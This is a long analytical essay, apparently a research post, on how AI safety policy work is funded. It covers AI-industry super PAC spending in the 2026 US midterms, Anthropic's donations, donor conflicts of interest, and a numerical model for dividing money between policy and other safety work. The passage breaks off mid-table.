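The $63 million is Public First's own figure, and the election filings show much less. By 1 December, Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported spending $18.5 million for or against candidates, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) gives $7.9 million for the Republican arm. The total is $26.4 million, about $37 million less than Public First's figure. The third super PAC may have spent some of the difference, and some may have paid for advertisements that praise a politician without telling anyone how to vote. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey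 "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to telephone him.

### Why win rates say little about influence

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, many of them in safe seats, and 41 won. A group can get a high win rate by supporting likely winners. Suppose 40 of the 48 had a 95% chance of winning without Leading the Future's money, and the other eight had a 50% chance. It could then expect 42 wins even if its spending had no effect.

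Public First's ten wins are just as hard to interpret. If all 17 of its candidates had started with an even chance, it could have expected 8.5 wins, and luck alone would typically move that number by about two. If its money had raised each candidate's chance by five percentage points, a large effect, that would have added less than one win, which is too small a difference to detect.

Counts of winning and losing candidates also don't show how the money was divided among them. Bores, who lost, received 57% of what the two party super PACs reported spending. In Florida's 25th district, Defending Our Values spent $1.6 million to help Scott Singer and oppose his Republican rival Daniel Franzese. Singer then lost the general election to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed with about $300,000 in the primaries. That race counts as a loss for one network and a win for the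 other, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election.

Money is more likely to have decided Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. NDTV Profit says she won narrowly, but Miller and colleagues say she "sailed" to victory, so even here the effect of the money is unclear.

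Candidates who win may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails and said that AI could "destroy our kids".

Leading the Future may still have benefited from its spending, because blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one. A new federal AI law needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who won't veto it. An opponent needs to win at only one of these stages, or come close enough to demand changes. Fifty grateful members in safe seats are therefore more useful to a network that mostly wants to block laws than to one that wants to pass them.

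Public First's best result may be the election of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. If Klein is right that about seven people end up mattering on an issue, two members who have already written AI laws could easily be among them. It is less clear how much Public First helped them win. Neither man is on the two party super PACs' lists of candidates they paid to support, so any help came in another form.

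Public opinion probably did more than either network. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Republican Senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points, even though a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the race. A national swing to the Democrats explains much of the loss, and AI may explain little of that swing. In a survey reported in June, voters ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance.

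### The Bores race

The networks fought hardest in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Reported figures for Public First's spending on Bores range from $13 million to $15 million, and the reported total for all pro-safety groups is $19 million. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker takes its figures from Federal Election Commission filings every six hours and replaces old filings with amended ones, so its December totals are the best available.

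| | Position on Bores | By 4 June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For | $3.0M | $15.0M |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.9M | not known |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.6M | not known |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | $4.2M | $8.2M |

The June figures come from Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, and the final figure for Think Big comes from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Adding the two smaller groups' June spending to the final $15 million gives $17.5 million for Bores. If they spent another $1.5 million in the last three weeks, the total would match Rogelberg's $19 million. The lower reports are probably early counts. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* and Citation Needed's *Public First* both give roughly $13 million for Public First.

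Think Big's advertisements argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU (2026). By early June, Think Big had spent more against Bores than Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent for him. Jobs and Democracy PAC then spent four-fifths of its money in less than three weeks and ended up spending nearly twice as much as Think Big.

Micah Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. He had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million to support him, so it is hard to credit Think Big with beating Bores. Leading the Future spent $8 million, but Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI regulation in Congress as Bores, and told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

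Kovacevich thinks both networks were spending to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know they would have help. On that view, the $15 million was partly meant to protect future politicians like Bores. The same money would have funded the 13-person policy group described earlier for more than three and a half years.

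OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the attack after the race that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the super PAC's funders, distanced himself from it in October. The dropped donation is one of the clearest successes for worried people inside AI companies, though it changed their president's political giving and not how the company builds AI.

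### How much came from Anthropic

Public First Action announced on 30 June that it had raised $80 million. A quarter of that was the $20 million Anthropic had announced in February. Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July, which brought the group's total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40%. Scripps News reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but this combines Anthropic's total after the July donation with the group's total before it.

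Anthropic (2026) said in its July announcement that both gifts were only for public education and policy, and that the group could not use them to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement had not mentioned this restriction. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the restriction became public in April, after a journalist asked whether the first gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Until then, newspapers had assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaigns, which probably made Public First look stronger than it was.

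The restriction matters less than it seems, because one donor's money can free up another's. If Anthropic pays for the polling and educational advertisements, other donors' gifts can go to the super PACs. Tax rules bar a 501(c)(4) from making elections its main activity, which most lawyers take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. On that reading, $40 million of Anthropic's money spent on education could allow the group to spend almost $40 million from other donors on campaigns.

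By late June, Anthropic employees had personally given the network's super PACs about $3.2 million, according to Citation Needed, including $1 million from Amodei and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PAC could use Amodei's gift in campaigns.

Most of the rest of the money is anonymous. By the end of September, the two party super PACs had received $23.3 million directly from Public First Action, 80% of everything they had raised. If Public First Action kept to the restriction, none of this was Anthropic's corporate money, but the group does not name its donors. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office quotes Carson as saying that the donors include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI wealth therefore paid for part of the campaign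 for stricter rules, but nobody outside the group can say how much.

### One strong group or many

In July 2026, after Bores lost, Anton Leicht argued in *The Flood* that safety money would soon do harm if it kept going through so few groups. He expected many AI company employees to become rich when their employers went public, and to want to spend some of the money on politics. He wrote that only a handful of safety groups in Washington had experienced political staff, and that those groups all followed much the same strategy.

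Leicht thinks concentrated money attracts opposition. When a few similar groups provide all the money, opponents can describe them as a single faction, raise money against it and spend wherever it spends. They can spend less than the faction if they make the race about who is paying. Candidates then decide that AI is more trouble than it's worth. Leicht says congressional leaders were already encouraging members not to take a stand on AI.

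Leicht divides political influence into getting politicians to care about AI safety and getting them elected. Persuading politicians is fairly cheap once somebody has found an argument that suits their own voters, but getting them elected is very expensive, as Bores's supporters found. Leicht would therefore persuade as many kinds of politician as possible before paying for hard elections. A Republican who worries about China may listen to a group of security hawks but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist may refuse to work with a group that takes company money.

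This requires organisations that don't exist yet. Leicht wants donors to say early which policies they would fund, and foundations to start building groups before the new money arrives. He accepts that the new groups would sometimes fight each other and that good political operatives will not take tactical orders from their funders.

His example of what goes wrong now is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the strongest state rules for frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and funded the government's testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state AI laws, as the industry had wanted for years. Several prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

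Leicht says he liked the draft but doubts it would have passed anyway. He worries more about the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the main groups about something else, and who now expects to suffer politically for saying so.

The case for rejecting the deal is stronger than the advertisement suggests. Suppose the draft is worth 5 points, a stronger law a year later is worth 8, and the state laws are worth 2 if Congress passes nothing. Holding out is then better if the stronger law has more than a 50% chance of passing. If the state laws are worth 4, the chance only has to be above 25%. Two people who care equally about safety can therefore disagree about the bill because one of them values California's law more. The Democrats' victory in November raised the chance of a stronger law, although it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto it.

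A single strong group is also better able to hold out against a weak bill. If there are five safety groups, the bill's sponsors need to win over only one of them to call it a safety bill. The main groups also want to keep together the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Few of its members would give up state laws in return for rules on frontier AI alone. Leicht himself takes seriously the argument that Democrats will lead on regulating technology and that no Democrat can build a majority against such a coalition.

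Leicht is more convincing about persuasion than about elections. Having more safety groups would probably not have protected Bores, since Leading the Future targeted him for the law he wrote. Three pro-safety super PACs supported him, and at that stage a fourth would mostly have bought more advertising. On persuasion, though, no single organisation can credibly speak to security hawks and left-wing populists at the same time. Donors could reasonably pay for several policy groups with different politics and keep one large fund to defend legislators under attack.

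The large fund may be less useful than its supporters hope. Fairshake spent $166 million on the midterms, more than the two AI networks combined, and Miller and colleagues say it did badly. It is hard for a fund to maintain a reputation for ending politicians' careers when voters dislike its donors.

### What this does to the case for building first

The strongest argument for building AI first is the money it produces. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action come to nearly half the estimated policy giving in 2025, and if its employees give away even a small part of their shares, they could give more than earlier donors had available. Much of this money would not exist, or would belong to somebody else, if worried people had stayed out of the industry.

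However, building AI also enriched opponents of strict rules, even at OpenAI, which people worried about AI risk had helped to found and fund. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to political campaigns in this election cycle, mainly Republican ones, more than Anthropic's two gifts. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, compared with the $80 million Public First Action announced six months later. Anyone who counts Anthropic's donations as a benefit of building first must also count Brockman's as a drawback.

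Money that arrives late also helps policy groups less, because the contacts and record of accuracy they need most take years to build, however rich their donors are. Anthropic's $40 million would fund the 13-person group for almost ten years. If donors had provided that funding from 2016, the group would have had contacts in both parties and a long record of accuracy when Hugging Face was attacked. Donors didn't need money from AI to start earlier, as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI shows.

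This weakens the argument for taking a capabilities job in order to give later, particularly for someone who expects the most important decisions within a few years. It isn't a reason for people who already have AI wealth to keep it. Policy groups didn't need them to build AI in order to have money in 2017, but the groups can use some of that wealth now.

### Keeping funded groups independent

Journalists were asking who paid for AI policy work well before the midterms. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI staff in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon fellowship. Critics feared that these staff would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to extinction risk, and steer them towards licensing rules that would benefit leading companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. In December, Politico reported that RAND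 had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

These reports usefully showed who had paid and who had access, but the funding was meant to provide access. Donors could fairly call it a success when CSET's staff moved into the White House, while critics could call it infiltration. Judging between these views requires knowing whether the advice changed to suit the funder.

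Company shares create a more direct problem. TNW points out that much of the expected new giving will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so independent scrutiny of AI will soon depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. If a foundation holds $1 billion of AI shares and gives away 10% each year, its grantees receive $100 million. If the shares lose half their value, the grantees receive $50 million and have to lay off staff. That would matter less if the fall in prices also meant that AI development was slowing down. But a serious accident could also cause the fall, and investigators would then lose funding just when they were needed.

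A donor who still holds shares in an AI company also has a conflict of interest, since a strict law could lower their value. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, which plans grants for AI model safety while most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team responsible. Government bodies can have ties to AI companies too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models, and it also runs a research fund whose backers, according to Manifund, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. This conflict is small because the fund pays outside researchers and not the institute's testers, but it could grow if nobody monitors it.

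The main fortune behind Coefficient Giving comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI. In October 2026, Coefficient announced a sensible policy of giving away its shares in the AI companies it invests in. But the policy covers only Coefficient's own investments, so a donor who keeps his Anthropic shares and asks Coefficient for advice still has a conflict of interest. The policy also allows exceptions, since Coefficient follows it only "by default".

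The Astralis Foundation follows a stricter rule and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. As Manifund describes it, the rule does not cover outside investors, who may own just as many shares in those companies. Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and had raised more than $60 million by August 2026, so a funder can refuse AI company money and still raise a substantial amount. But if every policy funder adopted the rule, the field would lose the donors likely to have the most to give.

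Policy groups can protect themselves more easily. They can ask donors to sell their shares and give cash, and to pay several years' budget in advance, so that they don't lose the funding if the market falls or they publish a report the donor dislikes. They can also cap donations from any one company's staff and investors at, say, a fifth of the group's income, though a new group with one big donor would find this very hard.

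### What evidence would show capture

Donors who make money from AI may choose to fund a group because it already agrees with them. Anthropic says it supported Public First Action because they shared priorities, including transparency rules, export controls on chips, and opposition to overriding state laws without stronger federal ones. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the donation changed anyone's views.

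A change in a group's position after a gift would be better evidence of the donor's influence, especially if groups with similar views and no such gift didn't change theirs. So would a pattern in the details of the bills it supports. An AI company might gain from rules that are expensive for smaller competitors and lose from rules that delay its own next model. If groups with Anthropic's money worked hard for the first kind and quietly dropped the second, it would be reasonable to suspect the money was why.

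The most telling sign of capture may be a safety group's silence, since a group that campaigns for AI safeguards would normally object if a leading company weakened one. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, the same month it announced its first gift to Public First Action. Researchers could test for capture by comparing what each safety group said about that decision with what it said about similar decisions at OpenAI, to see whether groups with Anthropic's money were gentler on Anthropic.

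Some evidence points the other way. Jaan Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic, but his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost AI companies money. Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models. Asking for strict rules carries little risk while they are unlikely to pass, so Anthropic's response would be more revealing if Congress came close to passing a law that would delay one of the company's own models.

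Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a group whose donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for this in April, noting that it campaigns for transparency but doesn't name its donors, while Leading the Future's main super PAC does. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to the network, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right, but Public First Action could name its large donors at any time.

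## Working out an allocation with numbers

A donor who has found policy groups she trusts still has to decide how much of her money they should get. Nobody has measured the quantities that would settle this. But a simple model can tell her what she would have to believe for a particular split to be right, and some splits require beliefs that few people hold. She can use it in five steps:

1. List the fields of work that might lower the risk, with the money each one gets from all sources, including other donors.
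2. Estimate how much doubling each field's money would cut the probability of catastrophe.
3. Work out the shares that follow from those estimates, and give to whichever field is furthest below its share.
4. Mark down any group that may not be ready before the decisions it hopes to influence.
5. Check that the field has people to use the money, and pay to find or train them if it doesn't.

### What a six-to-one split assumes

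The third step applies the earlier test of a rational allocation, which is that the last dollar in each field does the same amount of good. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) explains how Open Philanthropy uses this principle. According to Open Philanthropy's abstract, the paper covers the organization's global health and wellbeing grants, where a funder can at least estimate how many lives a grant saves.

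For AI risk, the funder also has to assume how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Open Philanthropy as treating returns to grants as "logarithmic by default". Under that assumption, each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of extra good.

Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that if people solve the best-value problems in a field first, each doubling of spending should buy roughly the same amount of further progress. This is because a field usually contains many separate problems, and some cost thousands of times as much to solve as others. He points out that American drug approvals have accumulated at a steady rate while research spending grew exponentially. He says the rule should also hold for lobbying for a range of related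 policy changes.

Suppose a budget *B* goes to two fields, with *x* for other safety work and *B* − *x* for policy. With logarithmic returns, the total benefit is

*w*₁ ln *x* + *w*₂ ln(*B* − *x*)

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the two fields. Doubling a field's money adds *w* × ln 2, however much it had before, so the weights measure what a doubling achieves. One more dollar adds *w*₁/*x* in the first field and *w*₂/(*B* − *x*) in the second. If one of these is larger, moving a dollar there helps. At the best split they are equal, which gives

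*x* / (*B* − *x*) = *w*₁ / *w*₂

The best split is therefore proportional to the weights. The same is true of three fields or thirty.

If policy gets 15% of safety giving, the working estimate used earlier, everything else gets about 5.7 times as much. A funder who thinks this split is right must believe that doubling all other safety giving would cut the risk about 5.7 times as much as doubling policy giving. If she thinks doubling policy giving would lower the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point, she must think doubling the rest would lower it by about 2.8 points.

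The table shows the results for four assumed ratios of weights. The last column gives the share of all safety giving that donors could lose and still do as well as they do now, if they divided the rest correctly.

| Assumed weights, other work to policy | Best policy share | Value of the next policy dollar (other work = 1) | Cost of keeping policy at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 5.7 | 29% |
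| 3 to 1 | 25% | 1.9 | 3% |
| 5.7 to 1 | 15% | 1 | 0% |
| 12 to 1 | 8% | 0.5 | 2% |

A moderate error in the split does little damage. The main funders expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. If policy should get 25% of that, keeping it at 15% is as bad as losing about $60 million. If policy should get half, keeping it at 15% is as bad as losing more than $500 million. The choice between 15% and 25% may therefore matter less than the people arguing about it think, provided that policy's current share is close to 15%. If its share is only 5% and should be 25%, the error is as bad as losing 20% of the total.

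A single donor should use her money to bring total funding closer to her ideal ratio, rather than split her own giving by that ratio. Suppose she has $100 million and thinks the ideal ratio of other safety work to policy is 3 to 1. Total funding, including hers, is $1.95 billion, so policy should have about $488 million. It has $280 million, and would still have only $380 million if she gave it everything, so she should give it everything.

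Companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement spend 360 times as much as policy donors give, a ratio that does much worse on this test. To defend it as a way to reduce risk, someone would have to believe that doubling the companies' spending would cut the risk 360 times as much as doubling policy giving. Even Amodei's case for building AI carefully, which depends on who the leading developers are, doesn't require that.

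### Where logarithmic returns fail

Returns may diminish more slowly than logarithmically. Suppose the value of the next dollar in a field is proportional to *x*^(−*η*), where *x* is the money the field already has. The best split makes the next dollar equally valuable in both fields, so the ratio of their funding is (*w*₁/*w*₂)^(1/*η*). Logarithmic returns are the case where *η* is 1, and returns diminish more slowly when *η* is lower. The weights now compare the value of a dollar in each field when both have the same amount of money.

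Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors. The study found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns (an *η* of 0.5) in new ones. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting contributors is a good way to measure progress.

With square-root returns, a 5.7 to 1 split is optimal when the weights are only 2.4 to 1. With the *η* of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy used in 2021 to model GiveWell's grants, the weights need to be only 1.9 to 1. A funder can therefore defend the present split by arguing that AI safety is a young field with plenty of good projects left, so putting most of the money into the better half wastes little. This is a better argument than saying that policy is hardly worth funding. But if only policy is young in this sense, the argument favors policy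 instead, and policy's best share rises as total funding grows.

The assumption of logarithmic returns also fails for very small budgets. Under the formula, the first dollar given to a policy group is almost infinitely valuable, but a group with one employee and no contacts may achieve nothing. If the 13-person group described earlier, at $4.1 million a year, is the smallest useful size, a donor with $4 million who gives 15% to policy would spend $600,000 on two employees and achieve nothing. She would need a budget of $27 million for 15% of it to support one such group. Smaller donors would do better to choose one thing or pool their money. Total policy spending is far above this minimum, but the groups Leicht wants for security hawks and left-wing populists have to start below it.

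The rule also applies only when there are many different problems to work on. A campaign for one bill is a single problem that ends in success or failure, and opponents may spend more in response.

The allocation rule stays the same even if technical research and policy help each other, as they do when a law requires safety tests and researchers develop tests that work. The common objection that the model seems to treat the two as separate is therefore less serious. The product formula used earlier for advocates and researchers allows for this interaction, and it leads to the same rule because the logarithm of *x*^*a* × *y*^*b* is *a* ln *x* + *b* ln *y*.

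### Whether a new group would be ready in time

Suppose a decisive moment for AI policy is coming, and that it has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't already arrived. The wait then follows an exponential distribution. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that the moment is still ahead halves every *m* years, so after *t* years it is 2^(−*t*/*m*). A group that needs three years to earn lawmakers' trust will be ready in time with probability 2^(−3/*m*).

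Forecasts for *m* differ widely. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, updated on 17 November 2026, gives a median of about the end of 2027 for AGI, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent*, from August, says AI will likely be able to do all AI research by itself in around four years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. These forecasts are for three different events, none of which is exactly the moment when lawmakers most need advice, but they give a range to work with.

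| Median date | *m* | Ready in time if trust takes 3 years | If it takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 13% | 50% |
| End of 2028 (assumed) | 2 | 35% | 71% |
| About four years | 4 | 59% | 84% |
| 2045 | 19 | 90% | 96% |
| 2050 (assumed) | 24 | 92% | 97% |

A funder loses almost nothing by starting new groups if the median is 24 years, but seven out of eight of them would be too late if it is one year.

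Earning trust faster helps a great deal when *m* is small. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent* describes people who went from knowing very little to being top experts in a niche within 12 months, because many AI policy questions are so new that nobody has studied them for long. A year of expertise doesn't establish a record of accuracy, but a group that combined such people with former congressional staff might be useful well before it is three years old.

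The exponential distribution is convenient, but it assumes the danger is the same every month, which few forecasters believe. With a four-year median, it gives a 16% chance in the first year, compared with about 10% in the same post. If the monthly chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, a group that needs three years has a 68% chance of being ready in time when *m* is 4, but only 21% when *m* is 2. If the median is exactly three years, the group's chance is 50% under any distribution.

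A funder who can't choose between two forecasts should average the probabilities, not the dates. If she gives equal weight to forecasts with medians of 2 and 24 years, the group's chance is 64%. Averaging the medians instead gives 13 years and a chance of 85%, which is far too optimistic.

Some short forecasts also assume that policy fails. The November median is for a world without a deliberate slowdown, which a policy group might achieve. If existing groups win a one-year delay, a new three-year group's chance rises from 35% to 50% when *m* is 2. Citing such a forecast as proof that policy work is pointless is therefore partly circular.

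### What to do if time is short

A new group that does no good until lawmakers trust it, and then does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as an existing one, is the better choice only if *m* is more than about five years. If *m* is shorter, the money does more good at groups that already have the contacts. The same is true of technical work, since a new laboratory also needs time to hire people and become productive. Short timelines therefore don't favour technical research over policy unless policy groups take longer to become useful than laboratories do.

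If policy work takes longer to pay off than technical work, the best split shifts moderately. Suppose the weights are 3 to 1 and half of all policy money has to go to new groups that take three years to pay off, while technical work pays off immediately. Policy's best share then falls from 25% to 18% when *m* is 2, but only to 24% when *m* is 24.

Short timelines make company jobs more valuable if the important decisions will happen inside companies before any law can take effect. But a new employee may also need years to earn managers' trust, so the formula applies to her too. Someone who already advises a company's leaders is in a much better position than someone who plans to.

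Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI timelines, thinks the median arrival date for superintelligence may be in early 2028 if nobody intervenes. In many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, he thinks avoiding a catastrophe would take a pause or a drastic slowdown in the next 6 to 12 months. He recommends that people without technical skills press the companies to slow down on their own and lobby in California. So even a forecaster with very short timelines sees a use for policy work, provided it doesn't have to wait for Congress.

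Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its authors call rough, concludes that people who can start work now can reduce the risk of an AI takeover most if AI research is automated in close to 2 years, while money does more if automation takes closer to 10. If AI automates its own development by the end of 2027, skilled people would be scarcer than money, because there wouldn't be time to start enough projects to use tens of billions of dollars.

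Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if the change comes around 2035 than if it comes in 2027, because societies would have more time to prepare and power would be less likely to end up with a few people. By that estimate, cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in a 2027 scenario. The estimate depends on value judgements, such as how to view Chinese influence, and many readers will reject it.

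Many people argue for acting on short timelines even if they are unlikely, because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out this argument but warns that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any level of spending. Any project looks worthwhile if the catastrophe it might prevent is large enough. The five steps avoid this problem by comparing each project with other uses of the same money.

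Preparation makes most sense when a funder is unsure when the decisive moment will come and expects some shock before it. A draft law for investigating AI accidents would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face, and it will still be useful if the next accident comes in 2035. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, who now leads Coefficient Giving's AI policy work in Washington, recommends policies that keep options open and do well across as many timelines as possible. Two people who can draft legislation cost about $600,000 a year, so drafting laws early is cheap insurance for a group that already has contacts in Congress.

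### Too few people to give the money away

Organisations can only put so much funding to use, which limits all of this. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. Its recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, the organisation usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, reports that Coefficient's technical safety team gave away $140 million in a year with three investigators, about $47 million per investigator.

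A commenter who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and that his fund grants millions after a month or two of part-time work. Coefficient replied that such groups may want a wider range of donors, may not meet its standard for additional funding, or may be waiting for someone to review them. It added that most of the new staff time would go into working out what is missing, designing an organisation to fill the gap and finding someone to run it, which takes far longer than judging an application.

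Both accounts are plausible, and together they suggest that the shortage hurts new policy groups most. A grantmaker might need a month to investigate either a $20 million renewal for a technical laboratory or a $2 million grant to start a policy group. If she has more money than time, she should compare what each month of her work achieves. The policy grant then has to do ten times as much good per dollar to match the renewal. A funder with no bias against policy could still neglect it for this reason.

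Coefficient has tried to save staff time. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. But hiring is also limited, because inexperienced grantmakers need managers. According to Manifund, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles by 15 October 2026, five weeks after Coefficient had said it was hiring aggressively.

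Policy groups have their own shortage, of people whom members of both parties already know. If donors doubled the estimated $280 million of policy giving and all the new money went to 13-person groups, it would pay for 68 groups, which would need 273 such people. In 2025, Green-Lowe counted about 56 full-time advocates in the whole country. Larger organisations would need fewer such people per dollar, but they would also need founders.

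Coefficient Giving's founder search, *Project Tailwind*, calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and has added talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. It cites deposit insurance, medicine's trial regulators, and aviation's certification authorities and incident investigators as models for what AI lacks. Most of these are public bodies with legal powers. Tailwind can pay people to develop the methods such a body would use, but a legislature would have to create the body itself.

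The Counterfactual argues that media and political campaigns could spend billions of dollars immediately, because advertising agencies, film studios and campaign firms already exist. But that spending may not reach many people or win much influence. The Counterfactual's own example, the documentary *The AI Doc*, had good reviews and an Oscar-winning director but took only $713,480 at the American box office, about 64,000 tickets. The midterms also gave donors little reason to think that tens of millions of dollars in advertising reliably buys influence.

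### How much more money is coming

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. As TNW reports, giving away 10% a year would come to about $37 billion, and she thought the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving called these figures reasonable as orders of magnitude but highly uncertain, since they depend on the value of two companies. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out that in earlier booms the wealthy gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. He also thought the estimate could be too low if donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years spend their money before it does.

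The table starts from $370 billion and assumes that AI safety gets 10% of the giving and policy gets 15% of that.

| Share of assets given each year | All causes | AI safety | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% (middle of Reich's range) | $4.6B | $460M | $69M |
| 5% (the usual minimum for a private foundation) | $18.5B | $1.85B | $280M |
| 10% (Ransohoff's rate) | $37B | $3.7B | $555M |

At the foundation rate, the new money would equal what the main funders expected to give in 2026, so policy giving would double. At the rate Reich expects, policy giving would rise by only a quarter. A group that hires this year because of Ransohoff's headline number is taking a considerable risk.

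Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, built a narrower model that counts only money likely to reach AI safety in a strict sense. In his base case, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost flat. The field can use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 funding well. About $20 billion would have to wait or go into building capacity by 2032, and the field could use the full amount from 2033. He calls this a scenario, not a forecast. Nearly all the funding depends on two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. A one-percentage-point change in the founders' combined ownership changes annual funding by $326 million, more than the whole estimate for policy in 2026.

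His estimate of the flow of money looks high, because AI safety would have to get 18% of Ransohoff's $37 billion in new giving to reach it. His limit on capacity looks low, because Manifund's figures for 2026 already come to $1.85 billion, or about $1.2 billion on a strict count. His baseline for 2025 is only $0.22 billion, so he clearly counts fewer things as AI safety than Manifund does, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If both corrections are right, the backlog will be much smaller than $20 billion.

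The expected inflow is a reason to give now. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's funding. If the new money raises policy giving from $280 million to $835 million, a dollar given before the increase does about three times as much good as one given after. Coefficient Giving also argues for giving now, because organisations need time to hire and plan, however much money they have. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, adds that large grants to established organisations depend on someone having made small ones earlier.

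If the field can't use the money, donors can spend it elsewhere. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) argues that the world can use $50 billion a year effectively, for example on new vaccines for diseases of the poorest countries. Donors therefore have little reason to fund a weak policy group merely because the budget allows it.

### One person choosing between three jobs

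An individual can use the same method with the earlier inequality for company jobs. Suppose a machine learning engineer has three options: do safety research at a frontier company, work on capabilities there while giving $200,000 a year to policy groups, or join a new policy group that needs three years to become useful. The Counterfactual puts most senior researchers' pay at $500,000 to $1 million, so she can afford the donations.

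Every number in the table is an assumption or follows from one. In every column, a point is the same small reduction in the probability of catastrophe. A $300,000 donation pays for a policy employee at an existing group who adds three points, so donations add one point per $100,000. The chance of being ready in time is based on a four-year median.

| | Company safety role | Capabilities role with donations | Post at a new policy group |
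|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by the work | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Share that would happen anyway | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Good she adds | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
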